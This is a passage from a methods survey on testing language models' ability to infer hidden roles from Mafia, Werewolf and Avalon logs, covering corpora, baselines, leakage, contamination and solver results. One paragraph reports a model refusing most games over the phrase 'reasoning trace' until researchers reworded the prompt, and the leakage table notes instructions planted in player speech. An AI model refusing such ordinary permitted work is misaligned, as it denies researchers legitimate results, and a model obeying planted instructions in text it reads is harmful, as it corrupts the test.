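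The variety of rules also affects the scores. Adding a short reminder of the rules to the prompt raised GPT-5-nano's multiple-choice score by 5.7% in relative terms and GPT-5's by 0.8%. A weak model may therefore lose points because it misunderstands a house rule, even when it has judged the players well enough.

Song and colleagues chose matches for their entertainment value and varied language. They criticise an earlier corpus of online Werewolf for idle talk, dropped connections and random moves. Their own logs are easier to follow, but ordinary players stop paying attention and vote at random, so an observer of an ordinary game has to tell carelessness from guilt. Results on skilled television players may not apply to ordinary games.

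### Games played by language models

Model-played games take much less human time to produce. The 20 games in Avalon-NLU took about 144 person-hours, counting all six players. Yang, Wu and colleagues generated 200 seven-player Werewolf games for *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026). Playing them and testing 40 open models on them took about three days on one workstation with four GPUs.

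The players in these games got the rules and whatever their role allowed them to see, but no advice on strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 then marked 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. Its labels matched those of two of the researchers on 144 of 150 messages. For each message, the tested model took the viewpoint of a surviving player on the village side and rated the accuser and the accused on a seven-step scale, from surely a villager to surely a wolf.

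Before reading the accusation, models of up to 4 billion parameters rated true wolves 0.8 steps more wolf-like than true villagers, and the gap was about 1.3 steps for models above 10 billion. The logs therefore contain evidence of players' roles that models can use. But Yang and colleagues did not test whether games between people contain the same kind of evidence, and they suggest mixed games of people and models as a next step.

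There are reasons to doubt logs generated by model players. Song and colleagues complain that these players speak in templates, regretting last night's death and urging everyone to find the seer. They also describe a game in which the Witch saved a villager from the wolves, then believed a wolf who claimed to have been the one attacked. An observer who expects players to use what they know could easily take her trust as a sign that she was a wolf too.

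When one model plays every role, a detector can score well by learning that model's habits. For example, if the model's wolves often open by calling for calm and its villagers rarely do, a detector could rely on that difference and then fail on games played by anyone else. Using several models doesn't always solve the problem. In the generated corpus of Saad and colleagues, two models wrote competing versions of the talk, but a judge model picked GPT-5.2's version 84% to 96% of the time, depending on the round.

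A tested model may also have an advantage on text from its own family. *SocialMaze* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated this advantage for a different task, in which models read model-written reviews and guess the age group and gender assigned to each invented reviewer. The estimate was at most 5.6 percentage points, and less than one point when comparing models of similar ability. The figure may differ for lies in Mafia, but a tester can measure it by generating logs with several models and reporting scores separately for each. An average over all the logs would hide a sharp drop in one model's score when another model writes the wolves' messages.

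### Games written by rules

Hidden Role Deduction, one of the six tasks in *SocialMaze*, uses statements written by a program instead of conversation. In each statement, one player says that another is, or is not, the criminal. The six players have four kinds of role.

| Role | Number | Role the player is shown | How the program writes their statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | 3 | Investigator | Always true |
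| Criminal | 1 | Criminal | True or false, chosen to mislead |
| Rumormonger | 1 | Investigator | True or false at random |
| Lunatic | 1 | Criminal | Written the same way as the Criminal's |

Each player makes one statement in each of three rounds. The model reads the game from Player 1's viewpoint and is told which role Player 1 was shown. It has to name the real criminal and work out Player 1's real role, which may differ from the one shown.

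This invented example needs only one round. Player 1 was shown the role of Investigator.

| Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|
| Player 1 | Player 2 is the criminal. |
| Player 2 | Player 6 is the criminal. |
| Player 3 | Player 6 is the criminal. |
| Player 4 | Player 6 is the criminal. |
| Player 5 | Player 2 is not the criminal. |
| Player 6 | Player 3 is the criminal. |

Suppose Player 1 is an Investigator. Then Player 2 is the criminal, and Players 3, 4, 5 and 6 have all said something false. That leaves only one Investigator when there should be three, so Player 1 must be the Rumormonger. The three Investigators are then among the other five players, and any three of those five include at least one of Players 2, 3 and 4. Those three players all named Player 6, so Player 6 is the criminal.

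In outline, the program checks each generated game by trying every possible role for Player 1 with every possible set of Investigators, 40 combinations in all, and discarding those that contradict the statements. It keeps the game only if the remaining combinations allow only one criminal and one role for Player 1. About 31% of games pass.

The test used 500 games in which Player 1 had each of the four roles equally often. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last row is a calculated baseline for a model that ignores every statement, takes the role it was shown as its true role, and guesses the criminal at random if that role is Investigator.

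| Model | Criminal, after round 1 | Criminal, after round 3 | Criminal and own role, after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.3 | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 | 80.4 | 65.4 |
| o1 | 42.5 | 76.6 | 60.8 |
| o3-mini | 45.8 | 65.4 | 55.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 41.4 | 78.4 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.4 | 45.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.5 | 53.5 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.5 | 46.5 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.6 | 46.5 | 25.2 |
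| Qwen-2.5-72B | 31.3 | 50.3 | 22.6 |
| Phi-4 | 32.8 | 45.6 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4 | 41.2 | 15.4 |
| People (average) | | | 64.2 |
| Believing the shown role | 35 | 35 | 30 |

The baseline gets both answers right whenever Player 1 is the real criminal, which is a quarter of the games. It also does so in a fifth of the games where Player 1 is a real Investigator:

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{5} = 0.30$$

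Only the five models that write out long chains of reasoning clearly beat it on both answers together. DeepSeek-V3 matches it, and the other six score lower. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is better evidence of what the task demands than of what current models can do.

The models had the most trouble identifying Player 1's role when Player 1 had been shown a false one. Xu, Wang and colleagues split those games by whether any Investigator had made a statement about Player 1. As the Lunatic, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified its own role in 88% of the games with such a statement and 45% of those without. This makes sense because a reliable player who clears the Lunatic contradicts the role the Lunatic was shown. The Rumormonger results, 83% and 32%, are more puzzling, because a player shown Investigator already knows that they are not the criminal and learns little about their own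 role from being cleared. Xu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a shortage of information. But if their filter works, every game contains enough information to prove the answer, and the models failed to find a longer proof.

### What rule-made logs leave out

Investigators in *SocialMaze* don't know who the criminal is, but their statements are always true because the program looks up the answer. If two players contradict each other, at least one of them is therefore not an Investigator. People playing Mafia can't look up the answer, so two players may contradict each other simply because one is wrong. In the sample Mafia game, Ben accused Dev and happened to be right, but an honest bystander could have accused Ana just as sincerely.

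The lies are also simpler. The Criminal picks a target and says yes or no by formula, and all the statements in a round appear at once. Nobody gives a reason, changes the subject, goes quiet or adjusts a story after a question, so the logs lack most of what a reader of a human game has to interpret.

Human games often stop with several teams still possible, as the sample game does before its last vote, and in those games the best answer is a probability. The *SocialMaze* filter keeps only games with one provable answer, so a model never gains by expressing uncertainty. It can even use this guarantee as a clue, the way a sudoku solver rules out a move that would allow two solutions. The filter discards 69% of the generated games, so the remaining ones aren't typical even of the program's own output.

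The benchmark's results are evidence that this matters. In its Find the Spy task, language models write the descriptions for a word game like Fu's, and the tested model has to name the odd player out. GPT-4o beat QwQ-32B on this task, 69.2% to 50.2%, but lost to it on Hidden Role Deduction, 28.8% to 52.0%. People averaged 84.4% on Find the Spy, more than any model, but two models beat them on Hidden Role Deduction.

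Training showed a similar division. Xu, Wang and colleagues trained two small models on worked solutions to Hidden Role Deduction. Accuracy rose by more than 9 points on a logic task about networks of friends and by about 6 points on Find the Spy, though some of the 6-point gain could be noise. On three tasks that depend on interpreting text, accuracy rose by only 0.4 to 2.4 points, well within the margin of error. Practice on games generated from rules seems to help mainly with other puzzles.

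Generated logs are still a good control. A tester can create as many as needed, add unreliable players one at a time and know that a perfect score is possible. A model that fails on them probably can't combine conflicting claims, so if it also fails on human games, the cause may be something other than misreading people. Testing on human games is still necessary even if a model does well on generated logs.

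### How much a small corpus can show

If a model names the whole hidden team in a share $p$ of $n$ games, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model that is right half the time, the margin of error is about 4 points either way with the 500 games of *SocialMaze*, 15 points with the 44 Mafia games and 22 points with the 20 games of Avalon-NLU. Stepputtis and colleagues kept only six games for testing, so their margin is about 40 points. They ran each model ten times on those games, which reduces the noise in the model's answers, but the results still depend on only six sets of players and lies.

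Asking about several rounds of the same game doesn't solve the problem either. Saad and colleagues get 82 rounds out of the 20 Avalon-NLU games, but the roles and players stay the same throughout each game, so one unusually good liar can skew the results from every round. Different games can also share players. In Avalon-NLU, 30 people filled 120 seats, an average of four games each, so if one person's role is easy for a model to identify, the model's score benefits repeatedly. A careful study uses the game as the unit of analysis and, where possible, checks that no single player accounts for the result.

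More human games would reduce the margin of error, but halving it takes four times as many. For Avalon-NLU, that would mean 80 games and nearly 600 hours of people's time. An approach that takes less of people's time is to use model-played logs to find large differences between models, then check whether the same models at least score higher on the human games.

### Whether the model already knows the roles

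Ibraheem and colleagues published their paper in July 2022, and Avalon-NLU followed in 2023. Both corpora include the players' roles. *Panda Kill* is online, with a host who explains each match at the end, and AvalonLogs is on GitHub. Any model trained on web data from after those dates may have the answers in its training data. This contamination could let a model name the mafia from memory while giving a plausible account of its reasoning.

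New games are the safest protection against memorization. People can play them after the model's training cutoff, or a program can generate them, and the tester keeps them private until the test is over. The *SocialMaze* generator is public, so anyone can make new puzzles instead of using the released ones. If a model does much better on published games than on new ones with the same rules and similar players, memorization is a likely explanation.

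With published logs, a tester can at least rename the players. The new names have to replace the old ones everywhere, including in nicknames and misspellings, and some lines will stop making sense. In one of the Mafia games, a player bets on Mandy because "Mandy is an evil name", which is meaningless once Mandy becomes Player 3. Renaming leaves the rest of the wording intact, so a model could still recognise the game. A drop in accuracy after renaming suggests that the names mattered, but the model may still be relying on memory if accuracy doesn't drop.

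Swapping roles gives a clearer signal. The tester exchanges two players' names throughout the log. Changing only the answer key would be wrong, because the players' behaviour came from their real roles. In the sample game, everything Fay said and did would now belong to Eli, and vice versa. The correct team changes from Dev and Fay to Dev and Eli, while the evidence stays the same. A model that works from the log should now name Eli instead of Fay, while one that has memorized the published answer will tend to keep naming Fay.

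The tester can also give the model the opening of a log and ask it to continue. If it reproduces later messages word for word, including unpredictable phrases, it has almost certainly seen the log. Greetings and simple accusations don't count, since any model might guess those. Running the same check on unpublished logs gives an estimate of how many matches occur by chance. The tester can also give the model only the players' names and ask which of them were mafia. With two mafiosi among ten players, a random guess names both correctly in an average of one game in 45, so even a few successes would be suspicious. A model that can do neither task may still remember enough to have an advantage once it sees the full log.

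Rewriting the messages removes more of the original wording, but it can also remove evidence. When Song and colleagues replaced the speeches in their Werewolf games with neutral summaries, DeepSeek-R1's multiple-choice score fell by 5.5%. The model may have lost memory cues or clues about the players, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

Contamination is harder to detect in a small corpus. If a model solves 12 of 20 published games and 8 of 20 new ones, the gap could easily be due to chance rather than contamination. Swapping names is a more sensitive test because the tester compares two versions of the same game, so differences in difficulty between games cancel out.

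## Deciding what the model is shown

Testers can build very different tests from the same log, depending on whose knowledge they give the model, where they cut off the log, and whether the prompt includes everything up to that point or only the latest round.

### The public log or one player's view

A model given only the public log has the same information as an outsider. In the sample game, adding Ana's view rules out one suspect, while adding Fay's reveals the answer. Gao and colleagues note that in their nine-player Werewolf games, a wolf, a seer and a villager may hear the same conversation but have different private evidence.

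Some tests show the model the game from one player's point of view, although the model never plays. Xu, Wang and colleagues use Player 1's view in *SocialMaze*, including a role label that may be false. Saad and colleagues use the view of an "Investigator", who is always good. This rules out one suspect and can also expose another player. When a two-player mission fails, an outsider learns only that at least one of the two is evil, but an Investigator who was on the team knows that the other player is. This happened in 85 of the 250 games in *AVCORP*. The corpus's reference answers, which a language model wrote without seeing the roles, named both evil players in 84 of those games, compared with 149 of the other 165.

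Private knowledge can account for nearly the whole score. In *CSP4SDG*, Xu and colleagues ran a logical solver on the human games of Avalon-NLU. Using only what the game's events prove, it gave players' true roles an average probability of 0.28 from the public view and 0.63 from Merlin's. But Merlin starts out knowing his own role and which two players are evil, though not which of them is the Assassin. Someone with that knowledge who ignored the game and spread the remaining probability evenly would score

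$$\frac{1 + 2\times\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + 2\times\frac{2}{3}}{6} \approx 0.61,$$

where the terms stand for Merlin himself, the two evil players, Percival (another special good role) and the two ordinary good players. The events of the game therefore added almost nothing. The paper gives 0.40 as the score for random guessing from Merlin's view, which credits him only with knowing his own role.

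The public view suits a test of what a model can infer from talk and votes alone. A player's view is fairer for comparing a model with the people who played, since they also used private knowledge when they voted. But a player's view can lead the model to answer as a player would. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by asking separate questions about the same Werewolf transcript, such as how likely Jamie is to be a werewolf and whether to vote Jamie out. The prompt includes a warning that a recommended move may not be what is wanted.

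### Where the log stops

The cut-off can fall at a particular turn, as in that study, or after every round. *InMind* gets 93 logs of increasing length from the 25 games it uses for role inference. Later cut-offs usually make the task easier. The reference answers in *AVCORP* name both evil players in 38% of games after the first round and in 97% after the fifth.

Those two figures come from different sets of games, however, because only 100 of the 250 games last five rounds. Comparing games of different lengths can also suggest that more evidence hurts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nine of the ten test games that ended in round 3 but only four of the ten that ended in round 5. The longer games may be harder to interpret because they mix successes and failures, whereas a three-round game has three successes or three failures in a row. To measure what another round adds, a tester has to cut off the same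 games at several points.

### Names, rules and instructions

Stepputtis and colleagues numbered the players in Avalon-NLU and used the same number for different people in different games, so that a model could not learn to recognise individual people's styles.

The prompt also needs the exact rules, because groups play these games differently. In the seven-player Werewolf of *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), the game reveals a player's role when they die, a guard can block the wolves' attack, and an elected sheriff's vote counts one and a half times. Under these rules, a night without a death is evidence that the guard blocked the attack, and a model that doesn't know the guard exists will misread it.

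Instructions about the answer can matter even more than the rules of the game. Saad and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, before any training, on the 20 Avalon-NLU games with two versions of a prompt. The shorter version explained the rules but did not say how many players to name. The model named exactly the two evil players in 1 game with the shorter prompt and in 8 with the longer one, so testing it with only the shorter prompt would have badly underestimated it. The longer prompt also added rejected proposals and advice on weighing evidence, so the missing number may not explain the whole difference.

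Wording can also trigger refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to continue in 16 of 25 *AVCORP* games because the prompt asked for a "reasoning trace", which Anthropic's software treated as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. After the researchers replaced the phrase with "report" and made a few similar edits, the model answered every round. Counting the refusals as wrong answers would have made the score depend on the prompt's wording.

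### The whole log or one round with notes

A model can read everything up to the cut-off, or it can read one round at a time and carry forward notes from earlier rounds. In 2023 the second format helped models that could take in only short texts. Current models can easily take in the longest Avalon-NLU history, about 8,600 tokens. *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (2026) still replaces the full dialogue with summaries, because long prompts are slower and more expensive. The summaries cover players' role claims, suggestions and suspicions. In the sample game, such a summary could leave out the vote in line 7, which is the best evidence against Fay.

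Notes also carry mistakes forward. If the model misreads a line on the first day and notes only that Ben is mafia, it can't go back and reread the line. A score in this format therefore measures note-taking as well as reading.

Results also depend on who wrote the notes. Saad and colleagues show their detector its own notes from up to two earlier rounds. With the corpus's reference notes instead, the untrained model solved 72% of the 25 test games, up from 24%, and their best trained detector solved 92%, up from 72%. Copying the answer in the previous reference note solves 18 of the 25 games, which is also 72%. The model that wrote the reference notes had not seen the roles, but the model that chose between competing versions had, and it broke ties in favour of the version closer to the truth.

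Xu and colleagues compared showing the whole chat with showing only the current round's chat, without notes. In Avalon, GPT-4o-mini's best guess was right for 20% of players with the whole chat and 12% with the current round. In the Mafia games that Ibraheem and colleagues collected, accuracy was higher with the current round alone (72% versus 62%), but calling every player a bystander would have scored about 79%. The whole log is the better default for an observer test because any other format adds a second task.

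### Routes of leakage

A game's file usually contains more than the players could see. Even the public part may reveal some roles, so a model could identify them without interpreting the players' behaviour.

| Route | How it gives away roles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Roles revealed at death | Line 8 of the sample game names Dev as mafia. | Keep the line, but score only players whose roles are still secret. |
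| Night victims | If the mafia can't kill their own members, every victim is a bystander. | State the rule and leave victims out of the score. |
| Private team chat | The hidden team plans its kills there. | Copy only public events into the prompt. |
| Moderator messages | Some go to one player and name others' roles. | Keep only messages that went to everybody. |
| Private notes, labels and scores | Players or researchers recorded what they knew. | Remove these fields before building the prompt. |
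| The final result | The winner, or a last guess at Merlin, exposes roles. | Stop before the deciding vote or guess. |
| Player order or names | Roles may follow the order in the file, or a name may hint at one. | Shuffle the order in every game and use neutral names. |
| Instructions planted in speech | A player's message tells the reader what to answer. | Mark all speech as quotation, and test with and without the message. |

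Deaths and announced roles are legitimate evidence that everyone at the table had, and deleting them would make later talk hard to follow. In the sample game, Fay's admission that she was wrong about Ben makes sense only after his death. The question needs to change instead, and at line 12 the model should name the remaining mafioso among Ana, Eli and Fay.

All private material has to be removed from what the model is shown. In *Cooperation on the Fly* (2023), the moderator sends Merlin a note listing the evil players. The players in *WOLF* (2025) keep private scratchpads, which the software saves for researchers, and a wolf may write there that someone is "likely a Villager". Leaks can also be less obvious. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* stores a confidence score with each player's guesses about others, and a wolf's score is always 10 for a teammate but between 3 and 9 for villagers.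 In Avalon-NLU, only evil players' messages carry labels for types of lie, so any such label identifies its author as evil. Listing the kinds of event that may enter the prompt is safer than searching for everything that must stay out.

The end of a game can reveal players' roles. For example, the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' solver on Avalon-NLU rises sharply in the assassination round, when a correct guess at Merlin establishes two roles. Song and colleagues also guard against leaks in the questions, using a "leakage prevention" prompt when building WereBench.

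Player order probably leaked roles in the Mafia results of *CSP4SDG*. When the solver used only night victims as evidence, it gave players' true roles an average probability of 0.70. Every assignment consistent with those deaths was equally likely, so picking one at random should have got about 70% of roles right. The solver's pick got 90% right. Since the solver goes through the assignments in a fixed order, it probably took the first of many tied options, and the mafia's positions in the file made that option unusually good. Adding accusations and votes, which break ties, lowered the solver's accuracy to 76%. A language model's accuracy rose from 62% to 89% when it was given the solver's pick, so the leak seems to have raised the model's score as well.

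Planted instructions are a risk mainly when the players are competing models. A message written to manipulate another player stays in the log, so the observer reads it too. Stepputtis and colleagues insert game events into the chat as messages from a seventh speaker called "system", and a player could try to fake one by typing in the same style. A careful tester gives real announcements a format that players can't produce. The tester also keeps any planted messages, because deleting them would hide something the other players reacted to, and reports the games that contain them separately.

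### The Avalon test of 2023

In the 2023 test by Stepputtis and colleagues, the six players were Merlin, Percival, two ordinary good players, and the evil Morgana and Assassin. Percival sees Merlin and Morgana but does not know which is which. The researchers set aside six of their 20 games for testing, three won by each side, and asked the models to label every player as good, evil or Merlin. The software that checked the answers would have accepted a list with three evil players, although each game had only two.

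The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-2-13B after checking that each could explain Avalon's rules. They also trained GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-2-13B on the other 14 games. Each model received the players' speech, the game state (proposals, votes and mission results) or both. In the full-history format, the model read everything so far. In the round-by-round format, it read a stretch of talk in which every player had spoken at least once, along with its own previous labels. The round-by-round format reduced the average input from 2,844 tokens to 974.

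The table gives F1 for identifying evil players, with the round-by-round score first and the full-history score second.

| Model | Speech only | Game state only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.20 / 0.33 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.46 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, trained | | | 0.38 / 0.41 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.39 / 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.34 | 0.33 / 0.22 |
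| Llama-2-13B, trained | | | 0.35 / 0.26 |
| Random guessing | | | 0.34 |
| Human readers | | | 0.72 |

The human readers had not played in the games they judged. They read each log round by round and were told not to look ahead. They clearly beat every model, though the gap was smaller for good players, where GPT-4 scored 0.68 and people 0.76. However, in one setting, where GPT-4 read speech round by round, it did slightly better than people at spotting Merlin (0.36 to 0.33).

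GPT-4 did better with the full history in all three columns, while Llama-2 did worse with it whenever the input included speech, which fits with the weaker model losing track of long conversations. Stepputtis and colleagues conclude that combining speech with the game state helps the GPT models when they have the full history. GPT-4 improves by only 0.03, however, which could easily be noise with six games.

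In a second task, the models were told who the evil players were and had to find Merlin, as the Assassin does. With both inputs, GPT-4's final guess was never right, while the human players found Merlin in half the games. The paper gives chance as one in six, but a guesser who knows the two evil players has only four candidates, so chance should be one in four.

### Later tests on the same games

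Xu and colleagues asked models to name the exact role of every player, which is a harder task. When five newer models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were given only the public view, their best guesses were right for 12% to 20% of players. Assigning the six roles at random would be right for 22% of players, calculated from the role counts, although the paper reports this baseline as 27%.

Researchers should check the prompt when models score below chance. When the models had the view of an ordinary good player, they gave true roles an average probability of 0.13 to 0.17. That player knows their own role from the start, which should by itself contribute a sixth, or 0.17, to the average. Either the models ignored information in the prompt, or there was an error in the prompt or in how the answers were processed. GPT-4.1 did hardly better than GPT-4o-mini, which also suggests a problem other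 than the difficulty of reading people.

Saad and colleagues used all 20 games, asked only which two players were evil, and gave the model the view of the first ordinary good player. One game's log records four good players failing a mission, which the rules forbid. None of their detectors solved that game, and they also report results without it.

In Saad and colleagues' tests, untrained Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 0.67 in the last round with the fuller prompt, compared with GPT-4's 0.58 in 2023. These scores don't show which model is better at identifying roles in Avalon, because Saad and colleagues used more games and a different prompt, and their model had five candidates instead of six.

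### Testing with speech or votes removed

An input ablation runs the same test with speech only, votes only and both, to help show what a score depends on. "Votes" here also covers deaths and, in Avalon, proposals and mission results. The cut-off and the question must stay the same across runs, and the tester should compare results game by game. A fourth run, with only the rules and the list of players, checks for leakage.

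| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Speech only scores about as well as both, and votes only does worse | The model gets most of its answer from talk. |
| Votes only scores about as well as both, and speech only does worse | The score is poor evidence that the model can interpret talk. |
| Both scores better than either alone | The model uses information from each, perhaps by checking claims against votes. |
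| Both scores worse than one alone | The extra material distracts or misleads the model. |
| All three are near chance | The log may hold little evidence, or the model can't use it. |
| The player list alone beats chance | The order or names leak roles, or the model remembers the game. |

GPT-4's full-history results in 2023 are closest to the first pattern, with 0.55 from speech, 0.33 from the game state and 0.58 from both.

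Removing the vote records doesn't remove all information about the votes, because players talk about them. In the sample game, Eli points out in line 11 that Fay voted with Dev. A model shown only the speech can therefore use the most important vote without seeing line 7. The tester can mark such remarks and run the test again without them. Good results from speech also don't show that the model detected a lie, since it may have repeated a perceptive player's suspicion.

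Saad and colleagues report that in *AVCORP*, mission results alone prove who both evil players are in only 12 of the 250 games. In the other 238, choosing at random among the pairs those results allow would be right 28.9% of the time, while the reference answers are right 92.9% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to dialogue, but their baseline leaves out proposals and votes, which also carry clues to players' roles. In the program that generated the games, only good players ever vote against a team that includes an evil member. The model that selected the reference answers also knew the roles. Running the detectors on the same games without the dialogue would better test how much the dialogue contributes.

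## Working out how much the log can reveal

A model that names the wrong team may have reasoned badly, or the log may not have held enough evidence for anyone to get the answer right. To tell which, a tester needs to know how well an ideal observer would do, meaning an imaginary reasoner that weighs everything in the log correctly. No model can beat this observer except by luck.

### Weighing every possible team

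The calculation starts with a list of every team the deal could have produced. The observer strikes out the teams that the events make impossible, weights each of the others by how well it explains the rest of the log, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Bayes' rule puts these steps into one formula:

$$P(H \mid L_t) = \frac{P(H)\,P(L_t \mid H)}{\sum_{H'} P(H')\,P(L_t \mid H')}$$

$P(H)$ is the probability of team $H$ before play begins. In a six-player game with two evil players, a random deal makes it 1/15 for every pair. $P(L_t \mid H)$, called the likelihood, is the probability of this log if $H$ were the hidden team. It is zero if $H$ could not have produced the log. The sum covers every team $H'$ of the right size.

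Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built this calculation into DeepRole, a program that plays five-player Avalon without talking. With a Merlin and an Assassin in the game, there are 60 possible deals. DeepRole starts with equal probabilities, then multiplies each deal's probability by how likely each player's moves would be in the role that deal gives them. This step considers the players one at a time, so it can leave some probability on a deal that would make everyone on a failed mission good. DeepRole therefore also sets the probability of any deal that contradicts the public events to zero.

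### Two failed missions

In a game with five players, A to E, two of whom are evil, there are ten possible evil pairs. A and B go on a mission, and it fails with one fail card. At least one of them must be evil, which leaves seven pairs. Then C and D go on a mission, and it also fails with one fail card. Each mission must have had an evil player on it, so only four pairs remain and E must be good.

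Suppose also that the talk and votes are twice as likely if A is the evil player on the first mission as if B is, and that they provide no evidence about C or D.

| Evil pair | After the first failure | After the second | With the evidence against A | From A's viewpoint, if A is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Possible | Possible | 1/3 | Impossible |
| A and D | Possible | Possible | 1/3 | Impossible |
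| B and C | Possible | Possible | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| B and D | Possible | Possible | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| A and B | Possible | Impossible | | |
| A and E, or B and E | Possible | Impossible | | |
| C and D, C and E, or D and E | Impossible | | | |

An outsider's best guess is A with either C or D, which will be right one time in three. If the evil players are B and D, even an ideal observer will name A and be wrong, so a wrong answer is not necessarily a reasoning error.

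Some wrong answers are reasoning errors. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* poses the same puzzle, with the added rule that an evil player fails a mission 70% of the time. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed to work out that the player who stayed behind must be good. A sample answer in the paper gives every player a 0.5 chance of being evil, which adds up to 2.5 evil players.

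The limit changes with the viewpoint. A knows that A is good, so B must have failed the first mission, and B's partner is either C or D. A can therefore name the whole pair half the time. The evidence against A doesn't help A, who already knows it is misleading. Testers who give a model player A's view should compare its score with 1/2 instead of 1/3.

For one log, a model's expected exact-match score can be no higher than the probability of the most likely team, $\max_H P(H \mid L_t)$. The average of this probability over all the logs is the ceiling for the test. If every game were like this one, a model that solved a third of them would be doing as well as possible. *SocialMaze* has a ceiling of 100% because the program keeps only games with one provable answer.

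### Turning chat into constraints

In the five-player example, the weight of the evidence is given, but in a real game somebody has to decide how much a remark like "this team is clean" should count. In *CSP4SDG*, Xu and colleagues do this with a constraint solver, a program that searches for role assignments satisfying a list of conditions. GPT-4.1-mini first reads each round and converts it into four kinds of constraint.

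| Kind | Example | Effect on the possible assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Somebody dies at night in Mafia | Removes those in which the victim is mafia |
| Phenomenon | A mission produces two fail cards | Removes those with fewer than two evil players on the mission |
| Assertion | A player claims to be Percival | Multiplies the score by 10,000 where the claim is true |
| Hypothesis | A player voices a suspicion, or votes | Adds a small amount to the score where the suspicion is right |

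Evidence and phenomena are hard constraints, and assertions and hypotheses are soft ones. Let $C$ be the set of assertions and $G$ the set of hypotheses, and let $a \models c$ mean that $c$ is true under assignment $a$. An assignment that survives the hard constraints gets the score

$$S(a) = \left(\prod_{c \in C,\; a \models c} w_C\right)\left(1 + \sum_{g \in G,\; a \models g} w(g)\right),$$

where $w_C$ is 10,000. Dividing each score by the total for all surviving assignments turns the scores into probabilities. Xu and colleagues checked every extracted constraint in the two datasets with dialogue by hand and found no errors.

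The formula departs from Bayes' rule in several ways. It adds the effects of hypotheses, although independent clues should multiply. If one clue raises an assignment's score from 1 to 1.5, a second clue of equal strength should raise it to 2.25, but the formula raises it only to 2. An assertion's weight of 10,000 treats the speaker as almost certainly truthful, even though some players are trying to deceive. Two rival claims to be Percival cancel out, but a false claim with no rival will dominate the result.

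The solver can weight a hypothesis by its information gain, the amount of uncertainty it would remove if true. In a ten-player game with two mafiosi, learning that a player is mafia cuts the 45 possible pairs to 9, while learning that a player is a bystander cuts them only to 36. With this weighting, the solver gives much more weight to an accusation than to a defence, even if players are no better at accusing than at defending, because information gain doesn't measure how likely the speaker is to be right.

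The solver treats votes only as opinions about their target. In Mafia, a vote to eliminate someone slightly raises the probability that the target is guilty, whoever casts it, and does not change the probability that the voter is guilty. In the sample game, the best evidence against Fay is how she, Ana and Eli voted, but the solver cannot use it. The extraction prompt for Mafia also has no rule for the roles announced after a vote, although every game Ibraheem and colleagues collected included these announcements.

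Working through the sample game by hand shows how much this loses. Xu and colleagues also tried fixed weights, 0.5 for a spoken suspicion and 0.2 for a vote. If lines 10 and 11 count as accusations, these weights give Dev a 58% chance of being mafia, Eli and Fay 50% each, and Ana 43%. Everyone at the table already knew about Dev, and an observer who understood the vote would have thought Fay much more likely than Eli to be mafia.

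### What the solver and the language model scored

Xu and colleagues tested the solver on Avalon-NLU, Ibraheem and colleagues' Mafia games, and AvalonLogs, which has no dialogue. Their main measure, marginal accuracy, is the average probability a method gives to each player's true role. The table shows the results from the public view, excluding four games in which a good player lied about their own role. The language model is GPT-4o-mini.

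| Method | Avalon-NLU | Mafia |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, whole chat | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Language model, current round's chat | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Random guessing, as reported | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Solver, hard constraints only | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Solver, with assertions | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Solver, with assertions and all hypotheses | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Language model, whole chat plus the solver's full results | 0.19 | 0.69 |

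The language model did worse than random guessing in both games, even if the correct random score for Avalon-NLU is the 0.22 implied by the role counts. The solver did only slightly better. Its score of 0.34 in Avalon shows that the public log supports at least some inference. Most of its gain over using the hard constraints alone came from players' claims about roles. In Mafia, the solver scored below the 0.79 achieved by calling everyone a bystander.

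The paper concludes that language models lack the reasoning these games require, noting that GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.59 from the mafia's viewpoint even though a mafioso knows every role. But the outline of the prompt in the paper's appendix lists only the viewer's role, the players, the history and the legal roles, and doesn't mention the viewer's known teammates. The solver did receive this private knowledge, as hard constraints.

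If the model never received the private knowledge that came with each role, the solver may have helped mostly by supplying it. Adding the solver's results raised the model's score from 0.13 to 0.44 from the Assassin's viewpoint and from 0.16 to 0.48 from Percival's. From the viewpoint of an ordinary good player, who has no private knowledge of anyone else, the score went from 0.13 to 0.12. Xu and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in March 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores would be a poor guide to current models in any case.

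AvalonLogs is big enough to test the soft constraints themselves. The researchers sampled one mission from each game and again measured marginal accuracy from the public view.

| Players | Language model | Solver, hard constraints only | Solver, with hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.272 | 0.278 | 0.258 |
| 6 | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.326 |
| 7 | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.243 |
| 8 | 0.253 | 0.256 | 0.244 |
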